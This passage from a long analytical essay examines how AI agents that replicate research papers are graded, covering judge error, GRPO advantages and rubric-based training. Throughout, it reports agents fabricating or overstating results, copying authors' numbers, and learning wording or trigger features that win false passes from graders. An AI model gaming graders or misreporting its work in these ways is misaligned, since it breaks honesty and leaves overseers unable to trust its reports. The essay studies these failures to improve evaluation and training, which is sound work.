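Still, passing 37 of 39 fixed checks is a strong result, and far better than the RECLAIM agents managed without the authors' code. GPT-5.4 may be a better model for this work, and it also had more help from a structured workflow, a large cluster, and up to ten follow-up prompts to continue if it stopped. The choice of papers helped too. They date from 2016 to 2023, several describe methods with many public implementations, and Bilionis co-wrote one of them. The study is good evidence that agents can replicate some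 well-known papers from the text alone, but weak evidence that they could replicate a paper picked at random from this year's conferences.

### The right number by the wrong route

The opposite error is to accept a result that the agent didn't obtain by running the paper's experiment. RECLAIM has nine clear cases in which an agent repeated a number from the authors' files. In a less clear case, the auditor accepted an attempt as a reproduction, but the model that labelled the outcomes classified it as a measurement of the wrong released item. The table therefore has 72 reproductions, although the auditor confirmed 73. At least one of the two models must be wrong about that attempt, and the score alone doesn't show that they disagreed.

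An agent can also test something much easier than the paper's claim. This was a constant risk in the ICML 2026 Open Reproductions event, where 1,221 participants used coding agents to produce 6,816 logbooks. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026) reports that an automated judge checked the logbooks and that verified claims counted towards a public leaderboard.

In its guide, Hugging Face told participating agents to run at least one substantial experiment for every claim where feasible. They could use a toy version only if the real setup was unavailable or impractical, and they had to label it as a toy. Replacing a paper's language model with a similar open one didn't require that label, as long as the original model wasn't the paper's contribution and the agent noted the change in the logbook.

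These rules are sensible, but participants could stretch them. One logbook, titled *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, describes a generic test for papers on language models. The test gives a model ten problems and checks whether it solves more of them when it can try each one several times. The stated justification is that most such papers claim improvements in accuracy, reasoning or efficiency. The model solved no additional problems with the extra tries, and the logbook's estimated reward is two points, for toy-scale work. Regardless of how the judge scored it, the test can't replicate any paper's result because it doesn't use any paper's method.

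The event's headline figure, Abid's 51%, is the share of papers with at least one verified claim, which is an easy standard to meet when a paper has several claims. If every paper had five claims, each with an independent one-in-eight chance of being verified, about half of the papers would have at least one verified claim. Repeated attempts by different teams raise a paper's chance further.

A high score is the weakest evidence of replication when a reviewer grades only the write-up. *MLReplicate* (Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues, 2026) reduced each of eight outstanding papers from ICML 2025 to a specification containing its hypotheses, experimental design, measures and main findings. It gave these specifications to six systems that carry out research and write a complete manuscript. The systems ran on older models such as GPT-4o and o3-mini, and two of the eight papers were position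 papers with no central experiment to replicate.

The systems produced 45 of the 48 planned manuscripts. Eight were under three pages, and an automated review process accepted ten of the other 37. Human experts then wrote three reviews of each accepted manuscript. In 59% of those reviews, they reported fabricated or unsupported claims. The automated and human overall ratings correlated at 0.29, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Since the experts saw only manuscripts that the automated reviewers had accepted, the correlation over all 37 might have been higher.

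CycleResearcher, the only one of the six systems that runs no experiments, did slightly better with the human reviewers than the others. The reviewers reported fabrication in a third of its reviews, the lowest rate of any system. With so few manuscripts, this could easily be luck, but it is an odd outcome for a replication benchmark. Gaddipati and colleagues wanted a coherent and plausible manuscript from partial information, and reviewers can rate such a manuscript without knowing whether anyone ran the experiment.

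### When the paper is at fault

An honest and competent attempt will also score badly if the published result is wrong or if the paper misdescribes how its authors got it. Agents in the Open Reproductions event found examples. Abid lists a flawed theorem about robustness, counterexamples that appeared too late for short experiments to catch, a training objective in the code that didn't match the one in the paper's theory, and an evaluation distorted by padding tokens, the filler that makes texts equally long. Several authors confirmed the findings and started making corrections.

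Agents also reported errors that weren't there. Salunkhe and colleagues note that the organisers rechecked every claim an agent had declared false, and Abid reports that some of these verdicts were wrong.

A claim can also be labelled "falsified" without a new experiment. In one *Falsification logbook*, the agent declared all six claims of a paper false after a few seconds of arithmetic on the paper's own tables. For example, the paper reports a 45% drop on one set of tasks, but the agent calculated about 35%. If the arithmetic is right, the paper needs correcting. But the agent didn't query any models, so the logbook contains no evidence about whether rerunning the experiments would give the same results.

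Mismatches between papers and their code seem to be common. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues had an agent compare the text of 100 randomly chosen papers with their code. It reported 609 discrepancies in the 87 papers whose code it could retrieve, and rated 388 of them as medium or high severity. Eleven researchers checked 120 of its findings and judged 1.7% incorrect, and 10% either incorrect or trivial. The agent could find the code behind every result it traced for just 8% of the papers.

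If a paper describes one training objective and its code uses another, an agent replicating from scratch that follows the text will build something the authors never ran, and may miss the published number for that reason. An agent that runs the released code may match the number without testing the method in the paper. A rubric based on the text will favour the first agent on code and the second on results, and neither score will show that the paper and code differ.

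Missing materials cause failures too. *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), an article from the Chinese outlet Huxiu (虎嗅网), describes a large test by SAI, an organisation whose founders include a University of Chicago computer scientist. SAI examined all 168 papers chosen for oral presentation at ICML 2026, less than 1% of submissions, and completed reproductions of 105. Only 34 had more than 40% of their claims reproduced, and only eight had more than 80%. Common problems included code that wouldn't run, missing files, broken software dependencies and results that didn't match.

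A missing file prevents a reproduction whether or not the claim is true, so these results don't show that 97 of the 105 papers are false. Cost also limited what participants could test. SAI put the median cost of a full reproduction at about $8,900, and 17 papers would have cost more than $100,000 each. Participants who relied on a $20 grant could rarely have tested more than a small piece of such a paper, so many of the inconclusive results in the Open Reproductions event reflect the limited budget more than the quality of the papers.

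### What partial credit is good for

The 2025 PaperBench scores are a good reason to keep partial credit rather than count only replicated results. On results leaves, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and o1 all scored 0.0%, so a benchmark made up only of results would have ranked them equally. On code leaves, GPT-4o scored 7.7% and o1 scored 43.3% when it had to keep working. This real difference in ability would have been useful to anyone trying to predict what later models could do.

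Partial credit also makes failures easier to diagnose than a single pass or fail for the whole paper would. An agent that passes most code leaves but fails on execution probably needs better debugging or more careful use of its time. If it passes execution but fails on results, the more likely problems are subtle errors in the method, too little training or a faulty paper.

Partial credit is better evidence of progress when earning it requires running an experiment, because many mistakes in research code become visible only when somebody runs it. A partial success in RECLAIM requires evidence that the agent ran something relevant and got a result that goes some way towards the target, whereas an agent in PaperBench can earn a similar share of the marks for code that has never run.

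Partial credit misleads most when people use it to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether an agent can check a paper before a company builds on it. Answering that question requires the rate of full success and the rate at which the agent wrongly claims success. An average of 60% could mean that the agent replicates six papers in ten and fails completely on the rest, or that it gets 60% of the way through every paper without finishing any. Only the first agent would be useful for this job, provided it could tell its successes from its failures.

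Overall scores can also rank agents misleadingly. o1 scored 3.4 points higher overall than Claude 3.5 Sonnet when o1 had to keep working, but Claude scored slightly higher for matching results. Both results scores were so close to zero that the difference between them means little. The overall scores therefore suggest that o1 was better at replicating papers, although neither agent had replicated more than a very small part of one.

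### Checks to make before trusting a score

A few questions will expose most of the problems with a published score, and a careful report should answer them.

- **How much of the score comes from results?** If the developers report only an overall average, it may consist almost entirely of credit for code. Look for a separate score on results and for the share of papers that the agent replicated in full.
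- **What is the percentage a percentage of?** In MLReplicate, the 59% refers to human reviews of ten accepted manuscripts, and it would be a mistake to apply it to all 45. SAI's eight successes are 8% of the papers it finished but 5% of the papers it examined.
- **Who set the tolerance, and when?** A margin that somebody fixed before the attempt is more trustworthy than one chosen afterwards or by the agent. It should also be narrower than the improvement the paper claims.
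- **How many times did the agent try?** On one PaperBench paper, o3-mini scored 68%, 54% and 14% in three attempts with the same setup. DeepSeek's 41% in RECLAIM's Run tier rests on a single attempt at each of 34 papers, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 26% to 58%.
- **What help did the agent have?** The scaffold, time limit, hardware and follow-up prompts can matter as much as the model. A score for "GPT-5.4" or "o1" is really a score for the model in one particular setup.
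- **Where did the number come from?** Somebody other than the agent should be able to trace it to a logged run, and ideally to repeat that run on a clean machine. Salunkhe and colleagues have published their transcripts, so a sceptical reader can open a few attempts that scored 8 out of 10 and decide whether they deserved it.

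## How judge error changes the reward

Judge errors mislead people who read test scores, and during training they also change the agent. The harm in training depends mostly on whether the error differs between attempts at the same task, because the usual training method uses only the differences in score between those attempts.

### How GRPO uses the scores

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) compares each rollout's reward with the average for its group, which consists of several rollouts of the same task. The result is the rollout's *advantage*:

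$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R},$$

where $R_i$ is the reward for rollout $i$, $\bar{R}$ is the group's average and $\sigma_R$ is its standard deviation, or spread. Training reinforces the actions in rollouts with positive advantages and discourages those in rollouts with negative ones, and a bigger advantage produces a bigger change.

Some versions, such as Dr. GRPO, don't divide by the spread, as Gupta and Joshi note in *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders. Falck and colleagues compare each rollout in a group of eight with the average of the other seven, which only multiplies $R_i - \bar{R}$ by 8/7.

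Suppose four attempts at the imagined paper on scrambled labels should receive rewards of 0.3, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0. The average is 0.575, so only the last attempt is above it. If the judge wrongly accepts the winning margin in one of the middle attempts and raises its reward to 1.0, the average becomes 0.7. The misgraded attempt moves from 0.075 below average to 0.3 above it. The real success is now also 0.3 above average, down from 0.425. The other middle attempt, which was just as good as the misgraded one and was graded accurately, drops to 0.2 below average. One false pass has changed the training signal for all four rollouts. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) describes the same effect in training on medical questions, where correcting a single false award could turn a positive advantage into a negative one.

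### Errors that shift or shrink every score

Many judge errors do much less damage than this. Suppose the judge passes a criterion with probability $r$ if the agent has met it and with probability $f$ if it hasn't. If the agent has truly met a share $p$ of equally weighted criteria, its expected score is

$$E[S] = rp + f(1-p) = f + (r-f)\,p.$$

If $r = 0.83$ and $f = 0.17$, an attempt that deserves 10% gets 23.6% on average, and one that deserves 60% gets 56.6%. The formula multiplies the true score by 0.66 and adds 17 points, so a 50-point gap becomes a 33-point gap. These values of $r$ and $f$ are only illustrative, because SimpleJudge's 0.83 is an F1, which doesn't determine either rate.

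Here is what happens to a group of four rollouts:

| True score | Judge's expected score | True gap to average | Judge's gap to average | True advantage | Judge's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23.6% | −25 | −16.5 | −1.39 | −1.39 |
| 30% | 36.8% | −5 | −3.3 | −0.28 | −0.28 |
| 40% | 43.4% | +5 | +3.3 | +0.28 | +0.28 |
| 60% | 56.6% | +25 | +16.5 | +1.39 | +1.39 |

The algorithm removes the 17-point shift when it subtracts the average. The gaps between rewards are still too small, but the spread has shrunk by the same factor, so dividing by it restores the correct advantages. A version of GRPO that skips the division would work with gaps only 0.66 times their proper size. According to Gupta and Joshi, this mostly slows learning, although it can also lower the final result if the training budget is fixed or if the algorithm penalises the model for moving away from its starting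 point.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, found a shift of this kind when Gemini 3 Flash graded 100 chatbot conversations. Its scores were 0.17 too high on average, but its ranking of the conversations still had a correlation of 0.81 with the reference ranking. A leaderboard based on those scores would be misleading, though the same judge might work quite well in GRPO.

The cancellation works less well if a lenient judge gives every attempt full marks, which leaves no differences to compare. It also works less well if the reward is a single pass or fail for the whole attempt. Dividing by the spread then doesn't undo the shrinkage, because wrong verdicts add to the spread. *Rate or Fate?*, a 2026 theoretical study of GRPO with noisy rewards, gives the average difference in advantage between good and bad rollouts as $(r-f)/\sigma_R$. If half of the rollouts deserve to pass, this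 difference is 2 with a perfect judge and 1.32 with the judge in the example. If $r$ equals $f$, the agent learns nothing from the reward, and if $r$ is lower than $f$, training makes the agent worse.

Judges are also more accurate on some types of criteria than on others, which in effect changes the rubric's weights. Suppose $r-f$ is 0.5 for code leaves and 0.9 for results leaves. One rollout deserves 20 points more than another for its code and 15 points fewer for its results, so it should come out 5 points ahead. On average, the judge gives it 10 points more for code and 13.5 fewer for results, which puts it 3.5 points behind.

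### Random errors and repeated judging

The formula describes averages, and any one score will differ from its average by chance. With the same $r$ and $f$, the standard deviation for a single leaf is about 38 points. If a rubric has $n$ equally weighted leaves and any two of the judge's errors have correlation $\rho$, the standard deviation of the whole score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n}\,\bigl[1 + (n-1)\rho\bigr]}.$$

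With 400 leaves and independent errors, the overall error is about 2 points. If the leaf errors have a correlation of only 0.1, it rises to about 12 points, the same as for a rubric with ten independent leaves. Adding more leaves would hardly help, because at that correlation the error never falls below 11.9 points.

The judge's errors within one attempt will usually be correlated. If SimpleJudge leaves out the file that contains the agent's main method, it may wrongly fail every leaf about that method. If it relies on a misleading comment in the code, it may wrongly pass several. A rubric with hundreds of leaves can therefore give a much noisier reward than it would if the errors were independent.

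Errors can also be correlated across the rollouts in a group. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, had a small model answer each of about 25,000 mathematics questions eight times and checked the answers with fixed rules. Errors on answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.53, so eight verdicts provided about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. Some of that correlation may arise only because some questions are harder than others. In replication, an error that adds the same amount to the scores of all eight rollouts would cancel out. But if the judge misunderstands the paper and rejects every correct version of a method, good attempts no longer score higher than bad ones.

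Noise does the most harm when the attempts are nearly equal in quality. Suppose eight rollouts all deserve 50% and the judge's scores vary by a point or two. Dividing by the spread makes the advantages from these random differences as large as those from real differences in quality. The highest-scoring rollout will get an advantage of about +1.4 on average, as much as the rollout that deserved 60% in the table above.

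Falck and colleagues measured how much of this noise their judge produced. They took 16 groups of eight rollouts from steps 430 to 461 of Faraday's training and scored every rollout eight times with the rubric judge and eight times with the plain judge, which uses one fixed prompt for all tasks. They then calculated how much of the variance within each group came from the judge disagreeing with itself. If $\sigma_s^2$ is the variance of the consistent differences between rollouts and $\sigma_n^2$ is the variance of the judge's noise, averaging $m$ scores gives a noise share of

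$$\frac{\sigma_n^2/m}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_n^2/m}.$$

Averaging three scores from the rubric judge gave the same noise share as averaging eight from the plain judge. This saves substantial judging time, since each session can last ten minutes. By this formula, the plain judge had about 2.7 times as much noise relative to its consistent differences. Falck and colleagues averaged three scores per rollout for roughly the last quarter of Faraday's training.

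Averaging a judge's scores doesn't remove consistent bias, which enters the formula as if it were a real difference between rollouts. Suppose a judge's random error is 10 points and its consistent error is 6. The total error is about 11.7 points with one score, 8.3 with three and 7.0 with eight, and averaging more scores can't bring it below 6.

### When errors depend on what the agent does

A consistent error is most dangerous when the agent can trigger it. Suppose the agent fails to get the winning margin on the scrambled-labels paper. In 95% of these attempts it reports the failure plainly, and the judge wrongly passes the margin criterion 10% of the time. In the other 5% it writes that the results match the paper within expected variation, and the judge wrongly passes the criterion 40% of the time. The margin is worth half of the points, so attempts with the confident wording earn 15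 points more on average, even though the experiment is no better.

This error doesn't cancel, because it raises the scores of some attempts in a group and not others, so GRPO makes the confident wording more common. The judge's false-pass rate on these failures is 11.5% at the start and 40% once every failed attempt uses the wording, although the judge hasn't changed. Testing the judge before training would have missed most of the problem.

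*Reward hacking* occurs when a model learns to raise its reward in ways that don't improve the work. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that whether a model can find and repeat an error matters more than how often the error occurs at first. Experiments with deliberately added errors support them. In a 2026 study of training on programming tasks, *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, researchers made a grader give wrong verdicts at random. The model's best average score on the unit tests was 0.892 with 5% false passes and 5% false fails, 0.869 with 30% of each, and 0.781 with 50% of each, when a verdict contains no information. These runs all used the same random seed, so small differences between them mean little. Some models tolerate much less error. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were wrong.

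Errors that a model can trigger do far more damage. Gupta and Joshi also describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which a checker for arithmetic problems accepted wrong answers that contained the trigger "python". Accuracy after training was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker.

Training doesn't always lead models to exploit grading errors more often. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined programming tasks whose unit tests naturally let some wrong programs through, and found that training didn't make false passes more common in any of three model families. The tests still separated right programs from wrong ones on average, and the models apparently found no general way to write wrong programs that pass. A paper-replication judge is probably easier to exploit, because it reads the agent's own account of its work.

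### Reward hacking with rubrics

In several studies from 2026, researchers trained models on rubric scores and checked for reward hacking. These studies are only indirect evidence about replication because they used medical questions, science questions and instruction following. Their tasks are also much shorter than replication, since the model writes one answer and runs no experiments.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. Every 25 steps, they looked at the criteria that the judge had failed at the previous check and now passed. They counted a new pass as wrong if GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all rejected it.

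| Judge used in training | Subject | Share of new passes that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | medicine | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | science | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | medicine | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | science | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising after the scores from the three stronger models had largely leveled off. The trained model's score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

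Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the stronger models on 83% of the medical criteria, about as often as SimpleJudge agreed with human graders on individual PaperBench leaves. The tasks differ, but the figures are a good reason to doubt that 83% agreement is enough for training.

The false passes fell into three groups of similar size. The judge passed criteria that the answer met only in part, credited the answer with content it didn't state, or accepted something on the right topic that wasn't what the criterion required. All three could easily happen in replication. For example, a leaf might require the agent to train both methods on scrambled labels, and the judge might pass it after finding the scrambling in the code for only one.

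In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately added flaws to the reward. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on a normal judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever the answer had some irrelevant feature, such as certain words, a fixed format, a blessing or self-praise. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings, after 68 to 478 training steps. In these settings, the normal judge's score levelled off or fell while the total reward rose. With the self-praise bonus, the model's HealthBench score fell from 42.8 before training to 36.1, whereas training without a bonus raised it to 47.4.

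The model found a bonus sooner if the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers. This is worrying for replication, where good attempts probably have neater plots and longer write-ups than bad ones. If a judge slightly overvalues neatness, training will at first increase neatness along with quality, and the hacking may be hard to notice until quality stops improving.

### Hidden rubrics and stronger judges

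Falck and colleagues hide the rubric from Faraday during training so that it will aim for a good replication rather than for particular criteria. This stops Faraday from writing a sentence to satisfy each criterion it reads. But an agent can adapt to a rubric without seeing it, by gradually learning from its rewards which answers the judge scores highly. Faraday attempted each training task more than 200 times on average, and all of the rubrics have the same five dimensions. The model in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments also learned to earn false passes without seeing the rubric during training.

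A designer can also hide the correct answer from the judge. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, trained a model on questions about images. When a criterion had a definite answer, a language model extracted the value from the response without being given the correct one, so it couldn't read the correct answer into a vague response. A fixed program then compared the two values. In replication, a model could extract the final accuracy from a log without being given the paper's reported value, and a program could check whether the difference was within the allowed margin. This would suit RECLAIM's numerical targets better than Replica's plots, but it wouldn't show whether the log was genuine.

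A stronger judge is the most obvious improvement. Mahmoud and colleagues' results suggest that it prevents a large share of the hacking, but it doesn't prevent all of it. Fan and Yoon took 1,000 medical answers that had earned credit, deleted the content each criterion required, and graded them again. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. Researchers could run the same test on a replication judge by deleting the function a leaf requires and leaving the comments and write-up in place.

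Replica's judge runs on GPT-5.5, a far stronger model than either of these. But Faraday also delegates much of its coding to GPT-5.5 later in training. If GPT-5.5 misinterprets a method when writing code, it may repeat the error when grading that code. A judge from another developer would reduce this risk, though perhaps less than one would hope. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models made such similar mistakes that their votes were worth only about two independent votes.

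Even a judge that makes no errors can only apply the rubric it is given. In the medical run with the stronger judge, graders who had the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions, but graders without it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including things, and only 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. Most of PaperBench's leaves also give credit for things that should be present, so an agent could gain points by adding code for every experiment in the paper without checking that any of it is right.

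### Clean reruns and vetoes

A clean rerun like PaperBench's shows that the code produced the numbers, but the code may still have run the wrong experiment. Rerunning everything would also nearly double the GPU time Replica needs for its attempts.

Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, used a check that uses fewer resources when they trained a model to write web applications. An application with invalid code gets a reward of 0, and one that would fail when run gets 0.1. Only working applications get rubric grading and a reward above 0.2, so a polished but broken application can't score higher than a plain one that works. Their system decides from the source code whether the application would run, so it can make mistakes that running the application would avoid.

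Reruns and vetoes work best together. Under Replica's averaging, fabrication can increase the reward even when the judge catches it. With a veto that sets the reward to zero, fabrication increases the expected reward only if the agent is unlikely to get caught. If an honest attempt earns 0.60 and an undetected fabrication earns 0.95, the two have equal expected rewards when the chance of getting caught is about 37%. If only a rerun can expose the fabrication, the trainers would have to rerun at least 37% of attempts, or make the penalty larger than the loss of the whole reward.

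The experiment by Egashira and colleagues suggests that occasional correct checks may not be enough. When they replaced the faulty checker with a correct one at every tenth training step, training still suffered. Preventing a collapse required a correct checker at every second step, and even then the model kept using the trigger.

A veto punishes only the cheating that the judge detects, so it also leaves in the attempts where the agent hid its cheating best, and GRPO will reinforce those. The better the judge is at finding fabrication before the veto takes effect, the smaller this problem will be.

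### Checking the judge again during training

Because training changes the agent's behaviour, a judge that matched human graders at the start may no longer match them 500 steps later. The simplest remedy is to have people grade new attempts at regular intervals. At the £150 per task that Falck and colleagues paid, 20 rankings after every 100 steps would have cost about £18,000 over Faraday's whole training, before bonuses. Their study of the judge was too small to detect a gradual decline.

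A second judge can provide an earlier and cheaper warning. *Rubric Dropout*, a 2026 study of rubric hacking, graded the model's answers every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another family. It tracked the gap between the two scores and the share of criteria that the training judge passed and the stronger one rejected. A widening gap suggests that the agent is learning what the training judge overlooks. A constant bias can't cause a false alarm, because if one judge is always 10 points more lenient, the gap stays at 10. Comparing the judges won't reveal weaknesses they share, so people would still need to grade some attempts, including ones on which the judges agree.

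There is little evidence that any of these defences works for long research tasks. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested defences against exploitable false passes during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. They found no training studies of grading errors in long tasks where the agent uses tools.

### Whether judging afterwards reduces hacking

Falck and colleagues suggest that their approach may weaken the incentive to hack the reward. A verifiable reward needs a test specified in advance, which gives the agent a fixed target to manipulate. A judge that reads the entire rollout afterwards can respond to whatever the agent did, which they describe as a "moving target". They add that Faraday tends to carry out experiments as intended where other agents take a shortcut to a figure that looks right.

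The argument has some force, because a judge with the full record can detect an agent steering a network towards the right curve through its starting values, a trick no one writing unit tests would have anticipated. However, the judge's general instructions, the rubric for each task and the judge's blind spots stay much the same throughout training. In the 2026 hacking studies, the judge also read each complete answer before scoring it, and the models still learned to exploit the scores.

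Falck and colleagues' evidence doesn't settle the matter. They chose the examples of Faraday's rigour from the tasks where their own judge put Faraday furthest ahead, so that group could include attempts in which Faraday had fooled the judge. They inspected these rollouts by hand, which makes the individual examples more convincing but doesn't establish how common such behaviour is. The judge rated Faraday about level with Claude on integrity, but if it overlooks a form of cheating in training, it will overlook it in that comparison too. They also didn't train a matching agent on a verifiable reward, so they can't attribute Faraday's behaviour to the way they judged it. They acknowledge that it "remains to be seen" whether training on open-ended tasks can reduce reward hacking at scale.

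## Training an agent to replicate papers

Inherent's Faraday is probably the best-documented attempt to train an agent on rewards from a replication judge. Former Google DeepMind staff founded Inherent in London, and the company announced $50 million in seed funding a few weeks before it presented Faraday in August 2026, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *小模型赢了GPT-5.5！这家初创公司有点东西* (2026). Inherent's chief scientist, Edward Hughes, told TechCrunch that the team was more interested in how it had built the system than in the system's victory over larger models. That emphasis is sensible because other researchers can try the training methods, while the victory rests on scores from the team's own judge.

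### A small model in charge of a larger one

Faraday divides the work between two models. Qwen3.6-27B, which has 27 billion parameters and freely available weights, is in charge and is the only model that the training changes. It reads the paper, plans the experiments and interprets the results. Its prompt forbids it to write code, so it delegates the coding to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Falck and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-5.5, the model behind Codex, has 5 trillion parameters, about 185 times as many as Qwen.

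Codex can't see the task or Faraday's earlier reasoning, so Faraday has to pass on everything Codex needs, including the time limit and the available hardware. The prompt recommends many small requests with one clear deliverable each, because a huge request is hard to correct once it goes wrong. Codex remembers earlier requests unless Faraday starts a new session. Faraday can run several sessions at once and work on something else while they finish.

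For the imagined paper on scrambled labels, Faraday might first ask Codex for a short run of the standard method alone. If the accuracy was far too low, Faraday would have to decide what to suspect and what to ask for next. Falck and colleagues want to train this kind of decision, and they leave the programming to a model already good at it.

The software around the two models is deliberately simple. Faraday has five tools, for running commands and for reading, listing, searching and editing files. Long conversations are not summarised, so if one exceeds 128,000 tokens, the most the model could handle in training, the attempt ends and the judge grades the work done so far.

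### One training step

Each step uses 10 of the 242 training tasks, chosen so that their papers are spread evenly over the years from 1990 to 2026. Faraday attempts each task eight times, for 80 rollouts per step. No task repeats until all of them have been used, so one pass through the set takes about 24 steps, and the full 659 steps make about 27 passes.

The judge then scores each rollout. If a rollout scores 0.70 and the other seven attempts at the task average 0.50, its advantage is +0.20.

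In ordinary GRPO, every token in the rollout gets that same advantage. This is crude for long attempts. Faraday's rollouts late in training averaged about 50 turns, and the turn in which it noticed a serious bug would get no more credit per token than the turn in which it listed the files in a folder. Falck and colleagues therefore had the judge divide the credit between turns. The judge gives every turn a weight, and the software rescales these weights until they average 1 per token. With rescaled weights $u_k$ and turn lengths of $n_k$ tokens, that means

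$$\frac{\sum_k n_k u_k}{\sum_k n_k} = 1.$$

The software then multiplies each token's advantage by the weight of its turn. Rescaling keeps the total the same, so the judge can move credit around within a rollout but can't add any.

Here is an invented rollout with three turns and an advantage of +0.20:

| Turn | Tokens | Judge's weight | Rescaled weight | Advantage per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
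| Suspects the data and asks Codex to check it | 1,000 | 3 | 2.14 | +0.43 |
| Drafts the write-up | 3,000 | 1 | 0.71 | +0.14 |
| Lists the files | 1,000 | 1 | 0.71 | +0.14 |

A drawback of the method is that the weights measure only how much a turn mattered, while the rollout's score relative to the other attempts determines whether training encourages or discourages that turn. The judge grades each rollout separately, so it can't take into account whether the rollout will score above or below average. If this rollout had scored 0.20 below the others, training would have discouraged the sensible check of the data three times as strongly as the file listing.

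The judge gave most of the credit to turns in the early and middle parts of a rollout, and it gave more credit to turns that delegated work to Codex. Falck and colleagues take this as a sign that the important decisions get higher weights. That is plausible, but neither of their human studies tested the weights.

Rollouts are long, and waiting for all 80 to finish before each update would leave expensive processors idle. Training therefore continues while they run, so a rollout may come from a version of the model that is several updates old. The software limits how far one update can change the model's behaviour and ignores tokens whose probability has changed too much since the model produced them. It also applies a small penalty for moving away from the original Qwen. The training was fragile even with these precautions.

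### Five stages and two collapses

Falck and colleagues changed the set-up several times during training, partly because of cost and stability and partly to move from shorter to longer attempts.

| Steps | Model behind Codex | Time per attempt | Judge scores per rollout | Credit | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | GPT-5.4 mini | 30 minutes | 1 | equal for all tokens | |
| 101–382 | GPT-5.4 mini | 30 minutes | 1 | equal for all tokens | higher numerical precision, doubled learning rate |
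| 383–489 | GPT-5.5 | 60 minutes | 1 | equal for all tokens | |
| 491–635 | GPT-5.5 | 60 minutes | 3 | divided between turns | |
| 636–659 | GPT-5.5 | 60 minutes | 3 | divided between turns | corrected captions |

Faraday trained for about three quarters of its steps without averaged judge scores or turn-level credit, both of which Falck and colleagues present as central to their recipe. Much of what it learned may have come from the simpler method used in those steps.

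Falck and colleagues tested turn-level credit by continuing to train a late version of Faraday with and without it. The average reward kept rising with turn-level credit but collapsed after about 50 steps without it. Around the time of the collapse, the randomness of the model's word choices rose sharply and then collapsed too. A gap between the model generating rollouts and the newer version in training had started to open before the collapse, and eventually grew a hundredfold. They often saw this gap before a collapse, so it could be a useful early warning.

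This is good evidence that turn-level credit helped at that point in training, but weaker evidence that such training needs it in general, since Faraday had already completed 489 steps with equal credit.

In the other test, Falck and colleagues trained Qwen from the beginning without the coding agent, so it had to write all the code itself. It scored lower than Faraday had at the same number of steps, even though it had 60 minutes per attempt and Faraday had only 30 at that stage. After about 300 steps its training collapsed. They suggest that a model that writes all its own code can't reach as high a score, but this run is weak evidence for that because it collapsed. The run also used the settings from the end of Faraday's training, which presumably included turn-level credit. If so, turn-level credit isn't enough to prevent a collapse.

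Developers may be able to train an agent with a cheap coding model and switch to a better one afterwards, at least when the two are as closely related as GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5. Falck and colleagues took the last version of Faraday that had worked only with GPT-5.4 mini and tested it on the held-out tasks with each model. It scored higher with GPT-5.5, without further training.

### How Faraday scored

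Falck and colleagues compared Faraday with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, each running in its own developer's coding software with extra-high reasoning effort. All three had an hour and the same slice of a processor. Each agent attempted every task eight times, and the researchers averaged the judge's scores.

Faraday's average score beat both Claude's and GPT-5.5's on 73% of the 242 training tasks. But Faraday had already attempted each of these tasks more than 200 times, so the 68 held-out AI-for-science tasks are a fairer test. Faraday beat both rivals on 60% of them. If the three agents were equally good, each would come first on about a third of the tasks, so this result is very unlikely to be luck. Faraday's lead in average score on the held-out tasks was modest, at 6% over Claude and 8% over GPT-5.5.

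The most informative comparison is with the untrained Qwen model, which had the same software and could also delegate to GPT-5.5. It scored lowest of all the agents, below GPT-5.5 working alone. The untrained supervisor apparently made Codex's results worse, and training turned it into one that helped. The improvement must therefore come from the training, not from pairing the two models. It would still be interesting to test a stronger model, such as Claude, in Faraday's place without special training.

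By the judge's scores on the training tasks, Faraday's main strength over Claude is that it carries experiments further. Most of its advantage came from higher marks for experimental effort, for supporting the paper's claim and for resemblance to the original figure. The two scored about the same on implementing the method faithfully and on integrity.

### Trying to match it with a better prompt

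Falck and colleagues tested whether better instructions could achieve the same thing as a long training run. They had Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite Codex's prompt 24 times. Before each rewrite, Codex attempted 10 training tasks eight times each, and Claude could read all the attempts so far along with the judge's comments. The final prompt was long and detailed, but Codex scored hardly any better with it.

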